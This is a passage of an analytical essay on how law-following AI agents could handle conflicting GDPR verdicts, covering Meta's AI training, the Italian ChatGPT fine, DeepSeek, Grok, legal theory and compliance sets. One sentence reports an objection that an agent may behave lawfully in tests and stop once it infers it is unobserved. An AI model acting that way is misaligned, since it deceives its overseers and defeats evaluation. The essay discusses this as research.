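At a conference, Germany's federal commissioner for data protection, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the start of the training "unbelievable", the Cologne ruling "inappropriate" and the Irish statement "misguided", at least in such a sweeping form. She agreed with the EDPB that legitimate interests can in principle support AI training, but thought the balance was different when the aim is to make money rather than to cure people. She personally believed that specific consent was necessary for data Meta had already collected, and she wanted legislators to decide the question. Bremen's data protection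 authority, LfDI Bremen, advised all residents to object before 27 May because it was unclear whether a later objection would have the same effect. Neither her remarks nor Bremen's advice was a legal ruling.

An agent counting opinions at the end of that week would have found that the Irish authority, the Cologne court and the Hamburg authority had all let the training proceed, but the three judgements were not independent. The court noted that its assessment matched the Irish authority's, which it knew from the press statement and from the Hamburg authority's description at the hearing. The Hamburg authority then withdrew because of the court's ruling and the Irish position. The court also did its own legal analysis, so its ruling provides some independent support, but much of the apparent agreement comes from one statement that contained no finding.

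The following months brought no firmer answer. In June a Dutch foundation, SOMI, asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training, which was by then under way. On 12 August 2025 the court dismissed the application as inadmissible, without settling whether the training was lawful. It held that the matter was not urgent, because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April. Pesch objects that SOMI was challenging an ongoing breach, and that it makes little sense to reject such a challenge because SOMI could have sued before the breach began.

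The report due in October 2025 had not appeared by the end of that year, according to the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI). The European Commission proposed amending both the GDPR and the AI Act to add explicit permissions for training AI models on personal data. The Hamburg authority thinks the Commission identified a real problem but chose the wrong solution, since spreading the rules over two laws could create new uncertainty. If legislators adopt such a permission, it may settle whether future training is lawful without showing whether Meta complied in May 2025.

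### The Italian case against ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had no establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority. Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023, after a data leak on 20 March, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban on conditions, one of which was a public information campaign.

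Within weeks, OpenAI responded to the ban by publishing a privacy notice, offering people a way to keep their data out of training and introducing an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force's May 2024 report contained only "preliminary views".

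On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, the Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it began training. The Garante also found that OpenAI had informed people inadequately, failed to report the leak to the Garante, set up no system to verify users' ages, and not run the campaign that the Garante had required. It ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

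By then OpenAI had a lead authority. It had founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment. Other authorities handed their ChatGPT files to the Irish authority. The Garante handed over only the material on breaches it considered ongoing, and kept the breaches it considered complete before 15 February 2024.

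The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It held that the Garante was entitled to open its case in January 2024 but should have transferred all of it to Ireland the following month. Since this was enough to decide the case, the court did not examine OpenAI's nine other arguments, including those about whether the company had broken the law and whether the fine was too high.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires its first EU establishment during an investigation, so the court turned to a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, pending cases move to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed to a passage describing the opinion as "mainly" about continuing breaches, and argued that the opinion did not cover completed ones. The court disagreed, reasoning that changes of establishment mostly affect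 continuing breaches but that "mainly" did not exclude completed ones.

Much of the court's reasoning is about legal certainty. Anyone can check the date of a final decision, whereas lawyers often disagree about whether a breach is continuing or complete. If competence depended on that distinction, a court would have to examine the substance of a case to find out whether the authority had been allowed to decide it. One company's conduct could also be divided among several authorities, as had happened here. The court added that the rule in the 2019 opinion reduces the risk that two authorities both consider themselves in charge, or that none does.

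Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, worry about the last of these risks. They point out that the court explained why Italy lost its competence but not how Ireland could have gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and the conduct at ChatGPT's launch was over before the Irish authority had recognised one. If Ireland can't judge that conduct and every other authority has lost the power to, no authority can, which they call an "enforcement vacuum". They suggest that the Court of Justice may have to resolve the question.

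Others, including the law firm ADVANT Nctm in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), assume that the case over the alleged breaches will pass to the Irish authority. The 2019 opinion supports this, since it provides for pending proceedings to continue before the lead authority, with the others cooperating. But the EDPB was interpreting the GDPR in that opinion, and it cannot create a power that the regulation does not contain. The Rome judgment also mentions that a concerned authority may act if the lead authority declines a case. However, the GDPR limits this exception to cases with mainly local effects, and ChatGPT's launch affected people across Europe.

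The Garante had received the ruling without its reasons in March, and said it could not yet assess whether to appeal. It removed the 2024 decision from its website "temporarily", according to the notice that replaced it (*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024). In mid-June, ADVANT Nctm described the Italian part of the case as closed "for now".

An agent that learned from official decisions would have labelled OpenAI's launch practices as forbidden in Italy from November 2024. After the annulment, it would have had no label for them, though the Garante's reasons may still be good evidence of how an authority would judge a similar launch. Cross-Border Data Forum doubted that the fine was proportionate, but considered the underlying breaches hard to dispute.

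The case also affects the check that Opinion 28/2024 requires of companies using other people's models. In 2025, the bicycle shop would have found a decision that OpenAI had not established a legal basis for its training. A year later, that decision no longer stood, although the training data and the law had not changed.

### DeepSeek and Grok

Like OpenAI before February 2024, DeepSeek has no lead authority, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. Italy has gone furthest by banning the service. The ban was still in force in March 2026, and Cross-Border Data Forum attributes it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with GDPR requirements. While the DeepSeek investigation was under way, *AI enforcement should be handled at global level, Italian official says* (Newman, 2025) reported that a Garante official had called for something broader than national measures.

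Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek to show what the Rome ruling could mean. If the company opened an Irish office and obtained recognition a month before one of the twelve authorities issued a fine, all twelve would lose their cases. Whether Ireland could then punish DeepSeek's earlier conduct in other countries would be as uncertain as it is for OpenAI. A law-following agent advising the company would have no reason to refuse to draw up such a plan, because opening an office in Dublin is legal and obeying the law does not require an agent to help enforce it.

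In August 2024 the Irish authority took a different route with X, applying to the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the company from training Grok on European users' public posts. No lead authority had used such powers against an AI developer before. X agreed to stop the processing permanently, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

The same authority went to court over X's training on public posts in 2024 and let Meta's go ahead in 2025. These responses may be consistent. Meta announced its plans in advance, gave users notice and an objection form, and changed its safeguards after months of discussion. According to Pesch, X users mostly learned from a viral post that the company was using their posts by default. An agent planning a third company's training could reasonably infer that advance notice and a working right to object improve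 the company's chances. It could not infer which of Meta's measures the authority considered necessary, or whether together they were enough, because neither case produced a reasoned decision.

### Sorting the disputes

Few of these disputes were about whether anyone had broken the law:

| Episode | Kind of disagreement | Formal verdict on the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in models | Breach at first, then the facts about each model | None in Opinion 28/2024, which sets general criteria |
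| Meta's training | Breach, for older posts and sensitive data; also priorities | Provisional finding of compliance in Cologne |
| ChatGPT's launch | Competence | Italian finding of breach, annulled |
| DeepSeek | Mostly priorities so far | Italian ban, with other investigations open |
| Grok's training | None between authorities | None |

In 2024 the dispute about models was over whether the GDPR applies to a trained model at all, which affects whether storing or sharing one can be a breach. The EDPB's opinion made the answer depend on how easily someone can extract personal data from the particular model. Developers can test that before release, and two authorities that see the same test results have less to disagree about. They may still differ over how much risk of extraction is acceptable.

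In the ChatGPT case, no other authority found that OpenAI had complied, so there is no sign that Italy was alone in its view of the law, though only Italy decided to keep part of the file. An agent waiting for the dispute over competence to end may never get a label if Christakis and Monga are right that nobody can now decide it.

Meta's training is the only episode in which official bodies drew opposite conclusions about the same conduct under the same law, but the disagreement was narrower than the public argument suggested. The Hamburg authority, the federal commissioner and the Cologne court all accepted that legitimate interests can be a basis for training AI models, and the Hamburg authority did not object in principle to using recent posts. An agent could have complied with both the Hamburg authority's and the court's readings by training only on what users posted about themselves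 after receiving notice and leaving out anyone who objected. This approach would have required Meta to give up many years of older posts.

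## Is there a correct answer that some of the authorities have missed?

In May 2025 the Cologne court and the Hamburg authority applied the same EDPB opinion to the same set of old Facebook posts and reached opposite results. A developer who builds a training set from official decisions now has two conflicting labels for one action. If one of the two bodies got the law wrong, the developer should remove its label, but if neither did, removing either label would discard a correct one. Legal philosophers have argued about disagreement among judges for more than a century, and four of them give answers that would produce different training sets.

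### Law as a forecast

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked readers to take the position of a bad man, who cares nothing for ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do to him, not what follows from the axioms of a legal theory. He sees little difference between a fine and a tax, and for him a legal duty is a prediction that he will suffer if he acts in a certain way.

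Holmes recalled a respected judge who claimed to issue a ruling only once he had no doubt left that it was correct. Holmes thought this was a mistake, and that people make the same mistake when they blame dissenting judges for not doing their sums properly. The logic of a ruling rests on a judgement, often an unconscious one, about how much competing interests are worth, and nobody can measure that worth exactly. The dispute over old posts fits this description well. Both bodies accepted that users could not have expected the training, but they disagreed about how far a right to object made up for that.

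On this view no official has missed anything. One forecast can accurately predict what the Cologne court will do, and another what the Hamburg authority will do, even if the two bodies disagree. The agent needs to know whose decision to forecast, and for which date. In October 2021, an accurate forecast of the Irish authority's decision would have favoured Meta's contract argument, while an accurate forecast of the Court of Justice's decision would have gone against it.

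The bad man closely resembles the AI henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues want to avoid. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers AI agents that obey only to escape sanctions, such as losing their assets, and sees several difficulties. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that cost them business, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and the threat of sanctions might not deter it anyway. But Holmes recommended the bad man's point of view only as a way to find out what the law is. An agent could forecast court decisions as the bad man does, without sharing his motives, and refuse to do whatever it expects a court to call illegal, even if no fine would follow.

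### A settled core and an open edge

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher Hart objected that a judge deciding a case is applying a rule she regards as binding, not predicting her own ruling. He gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because whoever made the rule never considered whether some of the park's quiet should give way to children's play.

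Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" and thought it was permanent. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so cases arise for which they have not decided what they want. An official who settles such a case chooses between open alternatives, and her choice can be reasonable without being the only correct one.

In some areas the law gives people a general standard and leaves them to weigh the competing interests themselves. Hart's example is reasonable care in negligence law, where people may learn what the standard required only after a court finds that they fell short of it. The test for legitimate interests works in much the same way, with clear cases at either end and disputed ones in between.

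Some officials' choices have more force than others'. In another chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart distinguished primary rules, which govern what people must do, from secondary rules, which are about the primary rules. Secondary rules include rules of adjudication, which give particular people the power to decide authoritatively whether someone has broken a rule. The GDPR's provisions on lead authorities and EDPB votes are rules of this kind.

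Hart compared such officials to the scorer in a game. The players can keep score without one, but once the game has an official scorer, the scorer's rulings are final. Those rulings can still be wrong, because the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer can misapply it. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". A player who keeps a private tally is applying the scoring rule unofficially, not forecasting the scorer's rulings. Similarly, a law-following agent that reads Article 6 for itself is applying the law unofficially, not forecasting what regulators will decide.

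Whether an authority has missed a correct answer therefore depends on where the disagreement lies. An official who departs from the settled core is mistaken, even if the ruling stands. The Dutch authority's view of commercial interests looks like such a mistake, because the GDPR's preamble names direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest. At the open edge, two officials can choose differently without either being mistaken, and the secondary rules determine whose choice prevails. No body with the power to settle the question of old posts for all of Europe has done so yet.

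Secondary rules can also leave questions open. Writing about the limits of the British Parliament's power, Hart said that a question may arise "to which there is no answer—only answers". Whether Ireland's regulator can judge ChatGPT's launch may be such a question, because the GDPR does not specify which authority takes over a case about a completed breach.

Disagreement is worse when officials no longer agree on what counts as valid law. Hart's example in *The Foundations of a Legal System* is South Africa in the 1950s, where the courts declared measures of the legislature invalid, the legislature created a special court that reversed those judgments, and the ordinary courts then declared the special court's judgments void. European data protection authorities are far from this point. They accept the same text and the same Court, and the Irish authority carried out the EDPB's ruling on Meta's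 advertising even while suing over another part of the decision.

### Right answers in hard cases

In *No Right Answer?* (1978), the American legal philosopher Dworkin imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. The community is divided over whether that alone makes it sacrilegious, and few of the legislators had thought about the question. Dworkin thinks there may well be a right answer, though most people would probably conclude that there is none.

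His argument begins with concepts such as "valid contract" and "crime". If the concept applies, a judge has a duty to decide one way, and if it does not, a duty to decide the other way. Lawyers talk as if one of the two must always be true:

$$p\lor\lnot p$$

An opponent could say that there is a third category between valid and invalid contracts, such as an "inchoate" contract that a judge may enforce or not, just as middle age lies between youth and old age. Dworkin answers that lawyers do not speak this way and that these concepts are meant to leave no such gap. Another opponent could grant that there are only two categories but say that sometimes neither applies, as with a person on the border of middle age. Continued disagreement among informed people does not prove this, just as disagreement about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower does not prove that there is no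 fact of the matter.

"Lawful" in Article 6 is a concept of this kind. If Dworkin is right, either the Cologne court or the Hamburg authority was probably wrong about the old posts, even if nobody ever proves which.

This is compatible with giving an agent a third label, "ask a human first". Dworkin points out that an official can have a duty to do something, a duty not to do it, or no duty either way, even when the facts that give rise to the duty have only two values, as when a tennis serve either lands wholly outside the service court or does not. Similarly, an agent can have three labels for an action that is either lawful or unlawful.

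Dworkin accepts that some cases may have no right answer, but thinks they are very rare in a mature legal system. The GDPR may be too young for this to be reassuring, since EU judges had still not ruled on the conduct in any of the seven EDPB decisions that companies had challenged. Dworkin also did not persuade Hart, whose postscript to his own book, a postscript published in 1994, still describes the law as partly indeterminate, according to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*.

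Finding Dworkin's right answer also takes moral judgement, because the correct reading is the one that puts the legal materials in their best light. He invented Hercules, a judge with superhuman powers, to show what a complete justification would involve. A language model can read more case law than any official, but reading alone doesn't settle how much it matters that a company uses someone's ten-year-old post in a way she never expected.

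### Contradictory demands as a failure of law

Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*, was concerned more with whether lawmakers have done their job than with which official is right. He described a king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, including by issuing laws that apply retroactively, are too unclear to follow, or contradict each other. Fuller argued that a complete failure in any of these ways means there is no legal system, while a partial failure makes the law worse at being law.

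Fuller's test for whether a rule counts as law is stricter than Hart's. *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022), a set of university course notes, explains that for Hart, a rule is law if it passes the tests that officials accept, such as a vote in the legislature. Fuller adds substantive conditions.

If two authorities gave a company orders that it could not obey together, Fuller would blame the legal system, not the company. Most GDPR conflicts so far have been milder, with one body accepting what another forbids. Somebody who wants to obey still cannot find out in advance what the law requires, so an agent has no label for whether the disputed conduct is lawful.

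### Rulings that apply to the past

The Court of Justice treats the correct answer as existing before it rules. In *Denkavit italiana* (1980), a case about Italian charges on imports, it held that its interpretation of a rule shows how officials should have understood and applied the rule from the time it came into force. The Court drew this from its treaty power to interpret EU law for national courts. In *Kempter* (2008), it added that such a ruling is "purely declaratory", meaning it does not create or change the law.

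Judgments interpreting the GDPR's rules on companies normally cover conduct from 25 May 2018, when the regulation began to apply. The July 2023 judgment on Meta therefore covers ads that a social network showed in 2019. Neither the Vienna judgments of 2020 nor the Irish draft of 2021 made the contract basis valid, even temporarily. Even if a lead authority approved a practice in a final decision and no other authority objected, a later judgment could mean that the practice had been unlawful throughout. Later judgments can also favour companies. The tennis judgment of October 2024 made clear that a purely commercial interest could be legitimate all along, but a Dutch shop that held back letters in 2020 has still lost the chance to send them at the time.

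Exceptions are rare. Only the Court can limit a ruling to the future, and it must do so in the judgment that first gives the interpretation. The people affected must have acted in good faith, and applying the ruling to the past must risk serious difficulties. The classic example is *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), in which a Belgian flight attendant claimed equal pay with male colleagues. The Court ruled that workers could not rely on the judgment to claim for earlier pay periods unless they had already started proceedings. It feared that back claims could bankrupt employers, and it noted that the European Commission had reinforced employers' mistaken impression of the law by not taking governments to court. Official error can therefore help a company's case, but the Court also requires the risk of serious difficulties. It set no such limit in its 2023 judgment on Meta.

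Even when a ruling applies to the past, national time limits and the finality of judgments can keep old cases closed. A past breach also does not automatically lead to a fine, because the Court held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that authorities can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach of the GDPR. A company that had relied on its lead authority's approval could argue that its breach was neither. It might still lose, because in *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court held that companies were not excused just because a lawyer's advice or a national authority's decision had led them to think their conduct was legal.

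The Court's doctrine resembles Dworkin's view, since it assumes the answer existed before anyone announced it. Hart suspected that judges sometimes "disguise this choice as a discovery". He also offered a way to reconcile the two views when he discussed governments returning from exile in *The Foundations of a Legal System*. Such a government may declare that its law applied throughout the occupation. The declaration is valid law, but the old system may still have stopped working during that time. Similarly, "Article 6 always forbade this" can be correct as a statement of EU law even though nobody could have looked up a settled answer in 2020.

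A developer therefore needs to keep separate records of $S(a,c)$, the label under EU law as the Court eventually interprets it, and $\hat S_t(a,c)$, the best label available on date $t$. The developer can use $S(a,c)$ to check whether an agent's past conduct was lawful and $\hat S_t(a,c)$ to check whether the agent decided sensibly given what it could have known.

### Three ways to use conflicting verdicts

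Suppose, with Dworkin, that there is one correct label and that each official body $i$ reports it with some chance of error, $\varepsilon_i$. Its verdict $V_i$ is then a noisy measurement:

$$P\big(V_i=S(a,c)\big)=1-\varepsilon_i$$

In training, the developer should pool the verdicts and give more weight to bodies with better records. If three authorities are each right in 80 per cent of hard cases and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 90 per cent of the time:

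$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$$

If two of the authorities copy the third, the figure stays at 80 per cent. Some of the apparent agreement after the Irish statement on Meta's training was copying of this kind. Wrong verdicts in a test set also limit what the test can measure. If a tenth of them are wrong, an agent with perfect knowledge of the law would score 90 per cent, and an agent that scored higher would have learned some of the officials' mistakes.

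On Holmes's view, each authority's verdict accurately reports a different thing, $V_i=S_i(a,c)$, so pooling the verdicts would lose information. The training data should record who decided each case, where and when, so that the agent learns to give different answers for Utrecht and Lyon. The agent should be tested on whether it can predict each body's next decision. The data don't determine whose answer the agent should obey, so the designer must still choose.

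The remaining possibility is that $S(a,c)$ has no value until a competent body supplies one, which fits Hart's open edge and Fuller's contradictions. Training the agent to label such cases "allowed" or "forbidden" would then teach it more confidence than the law supports. The cases are more useful as examples of unsettled questions. A tester would check whether the agent recognises that a question is open and follows its designer's instructions for open questions, and would not penalise it for failing to guess a later ruling.

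The disputes in the GDPR record do not all call for the same treatment:

| Dispute | Most plausible reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purely commercial interests | One answer, which the Dutch authority missed | The preamble already mentioned direct marketing |
| Meta's contract basis | Probably one answer | The EDPB's guidelines anticipated it in 2019 |
| Old posts in AI training | No answer yet | The EDPB listed factors but did not weigh them |
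| Similar letters from local shops in Lyon and Ghent | Possibly several answers, until the Court rules | Each authority decides its own local case |
| Competence over ChatGPT's launch | No answer yet | The GDPR has no express rule for this situation |

The first two look easier in hindsight than they were, and Dworkin would probably say that every row has one answer. As a rough test, if officials are missing an answer, their disagreement should shrink when they share a file and hear each other's arguments. Holmes doubted that taking more trouble would always bring agreement. The WhatsApp case offers some support for both views, because discussion ended one objection but left others for a vote.

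### The objection from conflicting legal orders

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that law is as stable a target as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. Her main objection is the technical one that an agent may behave lawfully in tests and stop when it infers that it is unobserved. But she also argues that treating law as a stable stand-in for society's values "ignores the complexity of legal pluralism" (several legal orders applying to the same people at once) and the possibility that legal regimes conflict.

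The GDPR record strengthens her point, because authorities disagreed even though they were applying the same text within one legal order. But those authorities share a court that can settle their disagreement, which limits the comparison. No court can do this between the EU and the United States. In the Google Analytics cases, for example, American law could require Google to hand over data that European law required website operators to protect.

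Hernandez Delgado gives more attention to a related problem, which is whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for the nearest strategy that the wording does not block. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out the purpose behind a rule, and she thinks this leads back to value alignment, with all the disagreement that law was supposed to avoid. If Dworkin is right that hard cases call for moral judgement, her argument is strong in those cases but much weaker in settled ones, where an agent can recognise a plain breach without a theory of privacy.

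Kolt and colleagues address the same difficulty, without naming her, in their reply about ambiguity. They argue that all written rules have this problem, and that law at least has partial remedies in its secondary rules, precedents and canons of interpretation. They contrast the large body of case law with the few short scenarios that OpenAI's specification offers to explain a principle such as "uphold fairness". They also expect AI tools to help, for instance by estimating the ordinary meaning of a disputed word.

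These remedies have limits in practice. Hart warned that canons of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but not remove it, because they are general rules that themselves need interpreting. Precedent is weaker here than the word suggests, since the EDPB reserves the right to assess later cases differently. Resolving disagreements therefore depends mostly on the secondary rules, which take time.

If a practice lasts $H$ years and a ruling takes $D$ years, the share of the practice during which an agent can consult the ruling is:

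$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{D}{H}\right)$$

The Court's answer on whether Meta could rely on contract as its legal basis took about five years to arrive. With that delay, an agent would have the answer for half the life of a ten-year practice, such as personalised advertising on a large network. The answer would come too late for a practice that companies abandon after three years, or for the training of a particular model, which ends even sooner.

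Delay does less harm when a ruling's test also applies to other practices. In the railway case, for example, the Court reused its standard from Meta's case. Kolt and colleagues' reply therefore holds for settled law and for recurring questions. It is weakest for new conduct, where a company's own specification may even compare favourably with the law. OpenAI's clarification of an ambiguous rule guides the model from then on, whereas the Court's clarification of Article 6 can also make years of past conduct unlawful. Until the Court rules, an agent is in the position Hart described for lawyers where the law is unsettled, when often the most they can usefully offer is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do".

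## Can an agent satisfy every authority at once?

An agent can comply without predicting any ruling if it finds an action that every authority would accept. Meta, for example, could have avoided the dispute over old Facebook posts by leaving them out of its training data. How much this helps depends on how often such an action exists.

### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the agent, including doing nothing. The actions that authority $i$ allows are:

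$$L_i=\{a\in A : S_i(a,c)=\text{allowed}\}$$

Joint compliance means choosing an action that every authority allows, so it has to lie in the overlap of their sets:

$$J=L_1\cap L_2\cap\dots\cap L_n$$

A prohibition removes an action from an authority's set, while a permission leaves it in without requiring it. If the French authority permits the bicycle shop's letter and the Belgian authority forbids it, the shop can comply with both by not posting the letter. As long as authorities only permit and forbid, abstaining is in every set, so $J$ cannot be empty.

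A duty rules out every option that doesn't fulfill it, including abstaining. If one authority requires an action that another forbids, the agent has no lawful option. The same is true if two authorities impose duties that can't both be fulfilled. For example, a duty to keep a file forbids deleting it, so it conflicts with a duty to delete that file.

Abstaining is less simple with data that a company already holds. The GDPR counts storage as processing, so a shop that leaves its old customer files alone is still processing them. To abstain, it would have to delete them, which it could not undo.

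Some lawyers would dispute that a permission and a prohibition are so easy to reconcile. *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory* (Vranes, 2006) argues that the usual definition of a conflict in international law is too narrow because it leaves out clashes between the two. Lawyers have rules for resolving conflicts, for instance that a later law prevails over an earlier one and a specific law over a general one. If they don't recognise a conflict, they cannot use those rules to ask whether the permission should prevail. Similarly, the bicycle shop obeys both authorities by not posting the letter, but it gives up something the French authority said it could do, even though nobody has decided that the Belgian authority was right.

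### Most GDPR conflicts left a lawful option

The main disagreements about lawful conduct in the GDPR record all pass the test:

| Dispute | More permissive view | Stricter view | Action open under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notice | A general list of interests is enough | The notice must link interests to uses of data | Write the more specific notice |
| Meta's advertising | A contract can justify behavioural ads | It cannot | Get valid consent, or show ads that ignore behaviour |
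| Commercial interests | They can be legitimate | They cannot | Write only to customers who have consented |
| Old posts in AI training | Meta may use them | Meta may not | Train on recent posts only |

The notice dispute involved a duty, but the Irish authority had never forbidden WhatsApp to say more. Websites that used Google Analytics could switch to a different tool. OpenAI could have met the Italian authority's demands without disobeying any other authority. The remaining options could be expensive. For example, asking for consent would probably have cost Meta some advertising income.

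One EU authority seldom requires what another prohibits, because Article 6 of the GDPR treats a legal obligation, such as the Lyon shop's duty to keep invoices, as a legal basis for processing personal data if EU law or a member country's law imposes it. This protection is incomplete because the national law must be proportionate. Duties imposed from outside the EU do not have this protection.

### Orders from outside the EU

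Under Article 48 of the GDPR, EU countries may recognise or enforce a foreign court or authority's order for a company to hand over personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, police ask the other country's authorities to obtain evidence for them. Article 48 does not affect the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data abroad.

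The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) state that a foreign order is not in itself a legal basis under Article 6 or a ground for a transfer. A company needs both, even if it faces sanctions for refusing the order. The EDPB finds that few legal bases would help. It rules out contract and considers consent usually inappropriate when a public authority is exercising its powers. Vital interests may cover specific emergencies, and legitimate interests may be available in exceptional circumstances. If a treaty provides for cooperation between public authorities, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the competent authority in the company's own country.

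The French cloud company OVHcloud tried to satisfy both Canadian and French authorities. In April 2024 Canada's federal police obtained an order requiring the company and its Canadian subsidiary to identify the customers behind four IP addresses in a national security investigation. The police wanted subscriber details and metadata, and the servers were in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud replied that a French "blocking statute" prohibited it from handing the data over directly. The French government confirmed that the statute applied and offered to speed up a request under the treaty between the two countries.

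On 25 September 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice ruled that the French parent company must hand over the data, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025) gives her reasons. She found that OVHcloud had a "virtual presence" in Canada because it did business there as a global company, and that the police could choose between the treaty, which could be slow, and a Canadian order. She also found that the company faced little risk because French prosecutors rarely enforced the statute, and that national security outweighed respect for French law.

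The dispute was about the blocking statute, but subscriber details are personal data, so the French parent also had to satisfy the GDPR's transfer rules. Unless one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions applied, both French and EU law forbade what Canadian law required:

$$L_{\text{Canada}}=\{\text{disclose directly}\},\qquad L_{\text{France}}=\{\text{do not disclose directly}\},\qquad J=\varnothing$$

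According to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*, OVHcloud risked a French penalty of up to €90,000 and six months in prison if it complied with the Canadian ruling, and contempt of court in Canada if it refused. The company sought a review of the ruling. Boero (2026) reported in *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud* that by August 2026 it faced possible criminal prosecution in Canada.

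Canada could have obtained the data through the treaty without a breach of French law, but only the Canadian police could choose that route. An agent working for OVHcloud could have preserved the data, pointed to the treaty and helped to prepare the appeal, but it could not have made the Canadian court accept the treaty as a substitute.

The lawyer behind privacylawyer.ca, who advises companies on police requests for data, objects most strongly to the judge's treatment of the French statute. A law's meaning does not change because a country rarely enforces it. A law-following agent has the same reason to reject the judge's approach when it decides whether disclosure is lawful, because an agent that treats a law as binding only when punishment is likely is close to the AI henchman. The likely consequences still matter to the people who must decide what to do when every option is unlawful.

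OpenAI faced a similar problem over keeping data. On 13 May 2025, an American court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against the company ordered it to preserve all its output logs. According to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve?* (2025), the order covered data that OpenAI would normally delete at a user's request or because of privacy obligations. OpenAI usually removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

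The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, except when the data are necessary for legal claims. OpenAI could have argued that this exception applied, though the argument would have been harder to defend for every chat by every user. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) raises but does not answer the question of whether the order violated the GDPR. The company wrote that it was complying "because we must follow the law" and that the demand did not fit its privacy standards. The law it was following was American, so an agent told only to follow the law would still have had to work out what to do about the GDPR.

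In October 2025 the court approved an agreement that ended the duty as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the order. The agreement also excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain so that OpenAI could comply with privacy law, according to *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris. *International Comity Prevails* (2024), by BMW's law firm Fasken, recounts an earlier lawsuit in Ontario in which the court let the German carmaker redact irrelevant personal data from the documents it had to produce. Both courts narrowed what the company had to do, which lowered its risk of breaking European law.

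OpenAI's default of inaction when top-level principles conflict works badly here. OVHcloud would have disobeyed the Canadian order by doing nothing. In OpenAI's own case, it is unclear whether inaction would have meant letting the automatic deletion run or switching it off.

### Three authorities and four actions

A smaller, invented case makes it easier to compare rules for choosing among authorities. A chain sells electric bicycles in three EU countries and wants its agent to train a model that predicts battery faults from customers' charging records. The agent has four options:

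- **Consent.** Use the records of customers who have agreed.
- **Opt-out.** Tell all customers, and use the records of everyone who does not object.
- **Anonymised data.** Remove names and serial numbers, and use everyone's records without telling them.
- **No processing.** Collect no charging records and train nothing.

Authority X allows all four. Authority Y rejects the opt-out because customers could not have expected this use when they bought their bicycles. Authority Z accepts the opt-out but thinks charging times and places would reveal who the riders are. It therefore considers the "anonymised" records personal data, which the chain would be using without notice.

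| Action | X | Y | Z | In the overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| Opt-out | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | No |
| Anonymised data | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | No |
| No processing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |

The chain can train its model if it first asks customers for permission. If only one in ten agrees, the chain will have a tenth of the records and may miss a rare fault, which would harm the riders whose privacy Y and Z want to protect.

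Now suppose that some of these bicycles catch fire in a country outside the EU. The safety regulator there orders the chain to analyse the records of every customer worldwide who has not objected, and to keep the serial numbers so that it can trace faulty batteries. The regulator's set contains only the opt-out, which Y forbids:

$$\{\text{consent},\ \text{no processing}\}\cap\{\text{opt-out}\}=\varnothing$$

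Doing nothing was the safest choice before the order, but now it is a breach.

### Obeying the strictest authority

No authority in this example is the strictest, because Y forbids the opt-out, Z forbids the anonymised data, and neither forbids more than the other. The rule therefore has to mean "do only what no authority forbids", which keeps the agent inside $J$. Before the fires, the agent would choose consent or no processing. It would not need to predict a ruling or work out which authority was competent, and no authority could fault its choice.

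The drawback is that another authority can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. Suppose an action is lawful, and each of thirty authorities independently has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly forbidding it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 0.45$$

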